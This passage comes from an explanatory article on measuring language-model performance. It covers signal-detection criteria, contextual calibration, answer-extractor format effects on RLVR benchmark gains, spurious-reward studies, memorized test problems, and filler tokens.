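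| "Yes" on true cases (H) | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| "Yes" on false cases (F) | 7% | 31% | 69% |
| d′ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| c | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| Accuracy if all cases are true | 31% | 69% | 93% |
| Accuracy if 90% are true | 37% | 69% | 87% |
| Accuracy if 50% are true | 62% | 69% | 62% |
| Accuracy if 10% are true | 87% | 69% | 37% |

The stronger string raises accuracy from 37% to 87% on a test where 90% of the cases are true, and lowers it from 87% to 37% on a test where 10% are true. The string doesn't help the model tell true cases from false ones in either test. The original prime-number test was as unbalanced as possible, because all of its cases were true.

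A balanced test, with equal numbers of true and false cases, prevents a model from scoring well by always giving the same answer, but the criterion still affects the score. In the example, the weaker string raises balanced accuracy from 62% to 69% because the model had been too reluctant to say "yes". An experimenter therefore needs to report H and F with and without the string, even on a balanced test. If d′ stays about the same while c falls, the string has mainly made the model readier to say "yes".

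True and false cases also need to match in other ways, such as difficulty. If the false cases are much easier, as most of the composites were, the test will mostly measure whether the model can reject easy cases. For a yes/no control string, each question could have two versions that differ in one fact, such as "Is Lima the capital of Peru?" and "Is Lima the capital of Chile?".

### Estimating the default answer

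Contextual calibration is meant to measure a model's default answer directly and then remove it. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues proposed the method in 2021 in *Calibrate Before Use*. The experimenter replaces the question in the prompt with uninformative text, such as "N/A", and records the probability of each answer. For every real question, they then divide each answer's probability by its probability on the uninformative prompt and rescale the results to add up to one.

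With two possible answers, this amounts to a subtraction:

corrected gap = gap on the real question − gap on the uninformative prompt

Suppose "Is N/A a prime number?" gives a gap of −3, and the same question gives −2 for 17077 and −7 for 16450. The model would answer "No" for both numbers. Subtracting the N/A gap changes their gaps to +1 and −4, so 17077, which is prime, gets a "Yes" and 16450 still gets a "No".

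The method subtracts the same number from every gap, so it leaves their order unchanged. It can correct a poor criterion but can't improve sensitivity. For example, if a prime and a composite have the same gap, their gaps will still be equal after the correction.

An uninformative input is also hard to find. "N/A" isn't a prime number, so a model that answers "No" may be giving the correct answer instead of revealing its default. A chat model may also ask which number the user meant. Different fillers can give different gaps, so averaging over several is safer, but a default for "N/A" may still not match the default for five-digit numbers. The method also requires access to the model's probabilities. It isn't suited to models that reason before they answer, because their reasoning about "N/A" would differ greatly from their reasoning about a real number.

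The experimenter can measure the gap on uninformative prompts with and without the control string. If the string adds about two points to the gap on these prompts and on both true and false cases, it is probably shifting the gap by a constant amount. If it adds three points to true cases and one to false cases, it has also increased the separation between them. When the experimenter has enough questions with known answers, measuring H and F on those is more direct than relying on an uninformative prompt such as "N/A".

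### Signal detection in recent studies

Two models with similar accuracy can make opposite errors. In *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) examined how well models distinguish cases where they should act, for example by calling a software tool, from cases where they shouldn't. On one benchmark, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64. But gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't have. A string that made both models more likely to act would probably help gemma-2-9b and hurt Phi-3.5-mini.

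Dong and colleagues also built their own test from questions such as whether to use a humidifier in a very dry room. Each tool appears in one situation that it improves and one that it makes worse, so always giving the same answer doesn't help. Of the 21 models whose criterion they could measure well with reasoning off, 18 were reluctant to say "yes". Of two releases of the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small, one leaned toward "yes" and the other toward "no". A user who switched between them might see a large change in the yes rate and mistake it for a change in ability.

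The criterion can include a preference for the word "No", as in the yes/no bias experiments described earlier. To separate this preference from reluctance to act, Dong and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act should now say "yes" more often, while a model that prefers the word "No" should still favor it. For four of the 16 models tested this way, the apparent reluctance was mostly a preference for the word. The other twelve remained reluctant after the researchers removed that preference.

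They then used activation steering to change the criterion deliberately. They also trained each of four models to imitate its own altered answers, which moved the criterion without significantly changing sensitivity. On other benchmarks, accuracy generally rose for models that had been too reluctant to act and fell for those that had been too quick to act. Steering produced some exceptions. On the tool-calling benchmark, it raised the call rate of an initially reluctant Mistral model from 37% to 55%, but accuracy fell by 3.2 points. The test had 600 examples, so part of that drop may be noise.

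The simple formula for d′ holds only if the evidence is equally spread out for true and false cases. If the spreads differ, moving the threshold alone can change d′, so a small change in d′ after adding a string doesn't prove that the model's ability changed.

One way around this is to collect graded answers, such as confidence ratings or logit gaps, and calculate the AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. The AUC doesn't depend on a threshold, and a value of 0.5 means that the scores don't separate the cases at all. In a pilot test reported in Laubrock's *Represented but misread* (2026), four commercial models judged whether short German chat messages came from a person or an AI. None of them labeled more than 16% of the AI messages as AI with any of five prompts. Yet Claude Opus 4.6's confidence ratings had an AUC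 of 0.69 to 0.90, depending on the prompt. Its ratings separated the messages fairly well, but its threshold for answering "AI" was so high that its answers hardly showed this. The June version of GPT-4 might have shown something similar if Chen and colleagues had asked it for ratings.

The smallest model in the pilot, GPT-5.4-mini, had an AUC of only 0.20 to 0.34, which means its ratings usually put human and AI messages in the wrong order. A bad threshold can't explain an AUC below 0.5, because it affects both kinds of message equally.

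In the main experiments, Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions, using both the models' answers and linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations. The probes separated human from AI text well, but the models' own answers did not, and post-training lowered the answers' d′ by 0.34 on average. The models also had to tell true statements from false ones, some of which contained a "not". In this task, however, post-training corrected the answers of several base models that had done poorly, though probes could identify the true statements almost perfectly in every model.

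These results show that answers can get better or worse while the relevant information remains available inside the model. They don't show that the model could have used that information without further training. A probe learns from labeled examples, and in the authorship experiments, simple classifiers based on word sequences also separated the texts well without a language model. When Laubrock added 2,000 labeled judgments of news texts to a model's training data, the model's answers improved on newspaper and textbook passages but came out in the wrong order on chat messages.

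## When is a higher benchmark score a real improvement?

A benchmark score can rise even if the model solves no more problems than before. The score usually depends on an extractor, the program that finds the final answer in a reply and compares it with the correct one. If the extractor looks in only one place, it counts a correct answer anywhere else as wrong. A control string or a round of training that moves answers to that place then raises the score. (The backticks around GPT-4's code in 2023 had the opposite effect and lowered its score on problems it had solved.)

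*Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) gives an example from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Asked for a runner's average speed, Qwen2.5-7B ended its reply with "The correct answer is B) 5 m/s." A version with further training ended with the letter B inside \boxed{}, a typesetting command that many math datasets use to mark the final answer. An extractor that reads only the box marks only the second reply correct. With that extractor, measured accuracy over 500 questions rose by 30.6 percentage points after training. With an extractor that accepts either form, the gain on the same replies was 9.8 points.

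### Splitting a gain in two

Suppose a model answers 100 problems with and without a control string. A strict extractor reads only the boxed answer, while a lenient one also reads answers stated in the text. In the table below, the rows show results without the string, and the columns show results for the same problems with it.

| Without the string | With it: correct, in the box | With it: correct, in the text | With it: wrong | Total |
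|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in the box | 34 | 0 | 1 | 35 |
| Correct, in the text | 20 | 3 | 2 | 25 |
| Wrong | 7 | 0 | 33 | 40 |
| Total | 61 | 3 | 36 | 100 |

The strict score rose from 35 to 61, but the lenient score rose only from 60 to 64. The string made 20 correct answers newly readable. The model also solved seven new problems and got three wrong that it had previously solved.

Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *Learned Reporting Preferences in RLVR Can Conflict with the Current Request*, write this split as an identity:

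strict gain = reduction in the gap between the two extractors + lenient gain

The gap, which is the number of correct answers that the strict extractor misses, falls by 22, from 25 to 3. The identity therefore gives 26 = 22 + 4, so 85% of the strict gain comes from format. The 22 exceeds the 20 newly readable answers because it includes two problems that went from correct in the text to wrong. The strict extractor had never counted those two answers, so losing them didn't lower the strict score. Finding how many problems became readable requires the full table as well as the two scores.

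A strict score also equals the share of replies the extractor can read multiplied by the accuracy among those replies. If the model boxes its answer in 50 replies without the string and in 95 with it, the 35% score is 50% × 70% and the 61% score is 95% × 64%. Accuracy among the boxed replies falls from 70% to 64% even though the model solves four more problems, perhaps because it had mostly boxed the easy ones before. An experimenter who looked only at readable replies would conclude that the string did harm.

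A lenient extractor makes mistakes too. For example, if it takes the last number in a reply, it may count a number that the model mentioned only in passing as the answer.

### How much of a reported gain was format?

Lyu measured this effect in released models that had gone through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). In RLVR, a model writes several replies to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the rewarded replies more likely. Most of the problems are in math or code. Developers often cite gains on other subjects as evidence that the training carries over.

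The study covers seven pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained directly from it by RLVR. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks under two prompts, one asking for the answer in a box and one without that request. Lyu scored the saved replies with extractors copied from public code, then again with a single new extractor. This fixed extractor reads an answer in a box, after "the answer is" or "Answer:", on its own line, or after "option" or "choice". It applies the same rules to both models in a pair and counts a reply as wrong if it finds no answer.

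Lyu defines a comparison as one pair of models on one benchmark under one prompt, scored by one public extractor. The main result pools 46 comparisons on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics. The four model pairs are Qwen2.5-Math-7B with each of two trained versions, Qwen2.5-7B with one, and Mistral-7B with one. The Mistral pair accounts for only two of the comparisons. The average gain across comparisons was 22.5 points with the public extractors and 4.0 with the fixed extractor. The difference of 18.5 points is 82% of the gain measured with the public extractors, with a 95% interval from 77% to 87%.

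The 82% is therefore a share of the total gain measured with the public extractors in those 46 comparisons. It doesn't mean that 82% of answers changed only in format. It also isn't a share of any gain that developers published, because Lyu generated new replies with different prompts and applied some of the extractors to benchmarks they don't normally score.

Four pairs, three benchmarks, two prompts and four multiple-choice extractors give 96 possible comparisons. Lyu kept the 46 with a clearly positive reported gain where the fixed extractor could extract an answer from at least half of each model's replies, and at similar rates for the two models. Including every comparison with a nonzero reported gain lowers the share to 75%. The 46 comparisons also overlap, since several extractors score the same replies.

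The extractors disagreed because the base models usually stated their answers in the text instead of in a box. Among replies the fixed extractor could read, 27% of the base models' contained a box, compared with 58% of the trained models'. On questions where neither model reached the length limit, the shares were 35% and 82%.

The result depends heavily on the choice of public extractor. Format accounted for 85% and 83% of the reported gain with two extractors that read only the box, and for 56% with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, which also searches the text for letters. On the ARC-Challenge replies described above, the gain was only 1.0 point with the Qwen2.5-Math extractor, and there was a loss of 1.8 points with a fourth extractor, which searches for a line beginning "Answer:". Lyu notes that the fixed extractor's figure of 9.8 points is too high for these replies, because that extractor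 missed some of the base model's answers.

To check the fixed extractor, Lyu had two language models each read 2,720 of the replies, with a third settling disagreements. Their answers matched the extractor's on 98.6% of the replies it could parse. They also found answers in some replies the extractor couldn't parse, and the format share calculated from their readings was 77%. No person read the replies, so an error shared by the extractor and the language models would have gone unnoticed.

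The pattern did not hold for the one larger pair with a clear gain. On Qwen2.5-32B and a version trained with a different recipe, format accounted for 2.1% of the reported gain over nine comparisons, with an interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. The 32B base model already boxed nearly every answer when asked, and the trained version rarely used a box unless asked. One pair isn't enough to tell whether model size, the training recipe or something else made the difference.

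A score can also rise because the model starts stating an answer at all, rather than because it solves more problems or moves its answer from the text to the box. In a pilot with a different prompt, 45% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's replies to MMLU questions stated no answer that the fixed extractor could read. Most of the gain measured with that extractor after training came from stating an answer at all. The format share in the pilot was only 31%, compared with 86% to 88% under the main prompts. A user would notice this improvement, but it doesn't show that the trained model knew more.

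Lyu also surveyed 18 recent releases, which reported 17 multiple-choice results outside the training subject. Developers computed 13 of these by extracting answers from generated text, so the same error could affect them, though by how much is unknown.

### When training fixes where the answer goes

Training in one answer format can make a model worse at using another. Chang and colleagues trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems. One version was rewarded for correct answers in a box and the other for correct answers after four hash marks. They trained each version five times with different random seeds and tested every model with requests for both formats.

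Before training, the model used the hash marks in 95% of its replies when asked to. After training with boxes, that share fell by 35 to 74 percentage points in four of the five runs and rose by 2.5 points in the other. In those four runs, almost every reply without the hash marks had a box instead. Two paraphrases of the request gave the same pattern. A string that reliably produces a format in one version of a model may therefore fail in the next, even if nobody trained the new version to ignore it.

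Strict scoring, which accepts only the requested answer format, would have made a format mismatch look like a large loss of mathematical ability. Under strict scoring, the average gain from matching the trained format to the requested one was 43 points, summed over the two requests. With Math-Verify, a program that reads answers in either format, the difference was −0.2 points.

On a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, training for the hash format raised the strict score from 11% to 75%. The lenient score rose by only 4.6 points, so 93% of the strict gain came from closing the gap between the two scores. Rewording the request raised the untrained model's strict score from 11% to 54%, about two thirds of the gain from training.

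Chang and colleagues also had people judge 625 replies from three experiments. Based on these judgments, Qwen2.5-1.5B's estimated gain in correct answers was 2 to 5 points, with a 95% interval from −27 to +30. The sample was too small to show whether the model had improved at all, but it did show that the 64-point gain in the strict score was at least 34 points too high.

Sometimes a strict extractor catches an error that a lenient one would miss. On the MATH-500 competition problems, a model trained to use hash marks wrote the right value in a box but the wrong one after the hash marks in 67 of 500 replies. In one reply it worked out −50 and then reported 50. The model had solved the problem, but software reading the requested field would have received the wrong answer.

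### Better scores from random rewards

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by RLVR with rewards that had little or nothing to do with correctness. The untrained model scored 49.4% on MATH-500, and every kind of reward raised its score. Format is one of several explanations for the gains.

| Replies that earned a reward | Gain in points |
|---|---|
| Those with the correct answer | 29.1 |
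| Those matching the model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Those matching a chosen wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Half of all replies, at random | 21.4 |
| Those containing any non-empty box | 13.8 |

Rewarding any boxed answer, correct or not, produced almost half the gain from rewarding correct answers. The effect of random rewards is harder to explain because they contain no information. Llama and OLMo models, by contrast, mostly stayed about the same or got worse with random and wrong rewards.

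Shao and colleagues traced much of the effect to the model's use of code. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65% of its replies. It couldn't run the code, so it also wrote a predicted output. Its answers were correct about 61% of the time with code and 28% to 35% of the time without (the paper gives different figures in different places). Training with random rewards raised the share of replies with code to over 90%. Averaged over the different kinds of reward, 58% of the improvement came from problems on which the model switched from ordinary language to code.

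A short string can have a similar effect. When Shao and colleagues made Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its replies with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4% with no training. The same opening lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 41.6% to 22.2% and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's from 36.8% to 15.2%. The string makes a model more likely to use Python without teaching it anything new, so it helps only if the model does better that way.

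### The Lorem ipsum prompt

Shao and colleagues also tested a meaningless prompt by putting about 70 words of Lorem ipsum placeholder text before each question. Here are Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results on MATH-500 with this prompt and four ordinary ones.

| Prompt | Accuracy | Replies with a readable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% |
| "Math Problem:" before the question | 55.8% | 72.1% |
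| From SimpleRL-Zoo, a training project | 63.2% | 85.4% |
| From Sober Reasoning, an evaluation project | 61.6% | 93.1% |
| Lorem ipsum | 68.8% | 84.1% |

The meaningless text scored 19.4 points higher than the default and higher than every ordinary prompt. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, the Spurious Rewards team's post about the result, asks whether this is a feature or a bug.

Readability explains little of the difference. Dividing accuracy by the share of readable replies gives the accuracy among readable replies, which is 63% for the default prompt and 82% for Lorem ipsum. If it had stayed at 63%, the rise in readable replies would have added about 3 points. This is an estimate, since the readable replies under the two prompts may cover different problems. Shao and colleagues also doubt that format explains much of the gain.

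The test used one passage of Lorem ipsum, so it doesn't show whether other meaningless text would work as well. But a difference of 19 points on 500 problems is far too large to be sampling noise.

The gains from training are also much smaller when measured against the best simple prompt, Lorem ipsum, instead of the default one. Training with random rewards brought the model to 70.8%, only 2 points above the untrained model's score with Lorem ipsum, so almost all of that gain disappears. About a third of the gain from correct rewards remains, since they brought the model to 78.5%, nearly 10 points above the Lorem ipsum score.

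### Why did random rewards work?

A benchmark score may rise after training because the original baseline was too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argued in a 2025 essay that several reinforcement-learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, reported lower scores for their starting models than official or standardized evaluations did. If the starting model is tested with an unsuitable prompt, training can appear to improve its reasoning when the model has mostly adapted to the prompt.

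Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence of this in *Reasoning or Memorization?*. Qwen's base models learned from text without chat markers, and applying the official chat template substantially lowered their MATH-500 scores. After further training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score mostly returned to the base model's score without the template under greedy decoding. The mismatch between the template and the text the base models learned from could also help explain the Lorem ipsum result, if the unusual text weakened the template's effect, but nobody appears to have tested that.

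Wu and colleagues think memorized test problems were the main cause. They gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and had them continue the text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of problems and gave the right answer for 53.6%, although the prompt never included the full question. For Llama-3.1-8B, the rates were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, Qwen's rates fell to 0% and 2%. This is strong evidence that Qwen's training data included many of the MATH-500 problems.

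Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with a chain of five or ten calculations. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily with correct rewards. With random rewards, training was unstable and produced little or no gain. Rewarding wrong answers made the model much worse. They conclude that the gains on MATH-500 came from recalling memorized answers.

The arithmetic test doesn't isolate memorization, because its problems are both new and of a different kind. Long calculations with decimal answers differ a great deal from competition problems, so a habit that helps on one might not help on the other. The training also used a different reward, which gave partial credit for close answers. A cleaner test would use new problems in the old style, such as those from the AIME 2025 competition, which took place after the models' release. Shao and colleagues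 found that on these problems, rewards other than the correct one changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points, and correct rewards had a clear advantage, which is consistent with the memorization account. But the competition has only 30 problems, which are harder than most of those in MATH-500, so a useful habit might have little effect there too.

Shao and colleagues favor a third explanation, in which a detail of the training method amplifies whatever a model already tends to do. The method, GRPO, compares each reply's reward with the average for the same problem. With random rewards, the resulting increases and decreases in probability cancel out on average. But GRPO also limits how far a token's probability can move in one round, here to between 0.8 and 1.2 times its old value. Past the upper limit, it blocks further increases but allows decreases, and past the lower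 limit it does the reverse.

For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit can take effect and the net push is upward. For a token at 0.02, the upper limit is 0.024, so a small rise triggers a push back down. Likely tokens therefore tend to become more likely even when the rewards are random. When Shao and colleagues removed the limits, random rewards no longer helped on average, though some runs still improved by chance.

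Wu and colleagues use the same calculation to explain how random rewards could bring out memorized answers, so this mechanism doesn't settle the dispute with them. Both a coding habit and a memorized solution consist of tokens to which the model already assigns high probability. They can also be the same thing, since Wu and colleagues found Python code in some of Qwen's solutions to incomplete problems. Shao and colleagues report that the model stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which recall of fixed answers can't explain. They also report that it stopped writing code when they retold the problems as different stories.

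Later work suggests that neither Qwen nor Python is essential. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that spurious rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic puzzle, even though the model almost never wrote code before or after training. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo-2 model with random rewards on questions made of random tokens. When an instruction to solve a math problem came before the tokens, held-out accuracy rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Training on the random tokens alone gave a very different result. The paper found the same pattern in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

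The 68.5% is the best of 32 runs, so a typical run may gain much less. The training questions contained no mathematics, so the model can't have learned to solve math problems from them. Because the instruction also asked for the answer after four hash marks, some of the gain may come from formatting. Scoring the replies with a second extractor would show how much.

Researchers also disagree about whether the limit on probability changes is strong enough to matter. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that training with random rewards and this limit mainly changes how varied a model's output is, and doesn't give the model useful information. The review *Checking the Checkers* (October 2026) describes a related view that strong models benefit from random rewards whatever their family. It leaves the question open because the studies differ in prompts, models and use of the limit.

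Under each explanation, random rewards taught Qwen no new mathematics. In the February 2026 revision of their abstract, Shao and colleagues write that large gains from random rewards can occur without "genuine capability improvements". With correct rewards, however, Wu and colleagues found steady gains on problems the model could not have memorized.

### Can meaningless tokens give a model more computation?

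Some meaningless tokens, which researchers call filler tokens, might help a model solve a problem it would otherwise get wrong. A typical example is a row of dots between the question and the answer.

A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited number of sequential steps before it produces the next token. A filler token adds another position at which every layer runs. That position can attend to the question, compute an intermediate result, and pass it to later positions in the next layer. The answer can then use more intermediate results.

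Suppose the task is to find whether any three of 12 numbers add up to zero. The numbers form 66 pairs, and 66 filler positions could each check one pair in parallel, testing whether the list contains a third number that brings the total to zero. The last position would then only have to detect whether any of them had found a match. Filler tokens help less when each step needs the previous step's result, because they don't add layers. Written reasoning does help with such problems, because each written token passes a result back to the first layer.

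In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) showed that a model can learn to do this. They trained a small Llama-style model from scratch on a version of the three-number task. With dots before the answer, it solved problems that it couldn't solve reliably when it answered immediately, and the advantage grew with the length of the list. But the skill was hard to teach. The training data had to include worked solutions whose steps the model could carry out in parallel, and training on solutions whose steps depended on earlier results didn't work.

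Chat models at the time didn't seem to benefit from filler text. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham et al., 2023) replaced a model's written reasoning with dots and found no gain in accuracy. *Think Before You Speak* (Goyal et al., 2023) had more success with a trained control token called "pause", which helped mainly when it was used in both pre-training and fine-tuning.

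Newer models can use filler without special training, according to measurements that Ryan Greenblatt published in December 2025. He made models answer competition math problems with no written reasoning and placed filler, such as a count from 1 upward, before the answer. This raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from about 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem several times had a similar effect and worked more reliably on weaker models. Accuracy rose gradually with the amount of filler, but too much filler often lowered it.

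### Separating computation from format

A 6-point gain is much smaller than the average 18.5-point format effect in Lyu's comparisons, so an experimenter has to rule out format before attributing the gain to extra computation. The reply should contain only the answer, with reasoning off and the opening prefilled where the software allows it. Otherwise the filler might lead the model to write out some of its working, which could raise accuracy by itself. Scoring the replies with a second answer extractor shows whether the model solved more problems or only made its answers easier to find.

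Several changes to the filler can also help tell the explanations apart.

| Change | Expected result if extra computation helps | Expected result if the gain comes from format |
|---|---|---|
| Move the filler from after the question to before it | The gain disappears | The gain may remain |
| Use 10, 30, then 100 filler tokens | The gain grows with the number, up to a point | Most of the gain may appear with the first few |
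| Replace dots with numbers or random words | The gain stays roughly similar | The gain may depend on the particular text |
| Use problems whose steps must follow one another | The gain shrinks | The gain stays about the same |

The filler's position is the most informative of these. A chat model's computation at each token can use only the text up to that point, so filler can help the model work on a question only if it comes after the question. Repeating the problem is a less clean test because it adds token positions and also lets the model reread the start of the problem after seeing the end. Placing a different problem of the same length between the question and the answer would add positions without the rereading, though it might also distract the model.

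The Lorem ipsum text came before each question, so the model could not have used those tokens to work on the problem. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could also write out its reasoning, which gave it far more computation than 70 extra words would. The 19-point gain probably came from a change in how the model approached the problems, like the change the Python opening caused.
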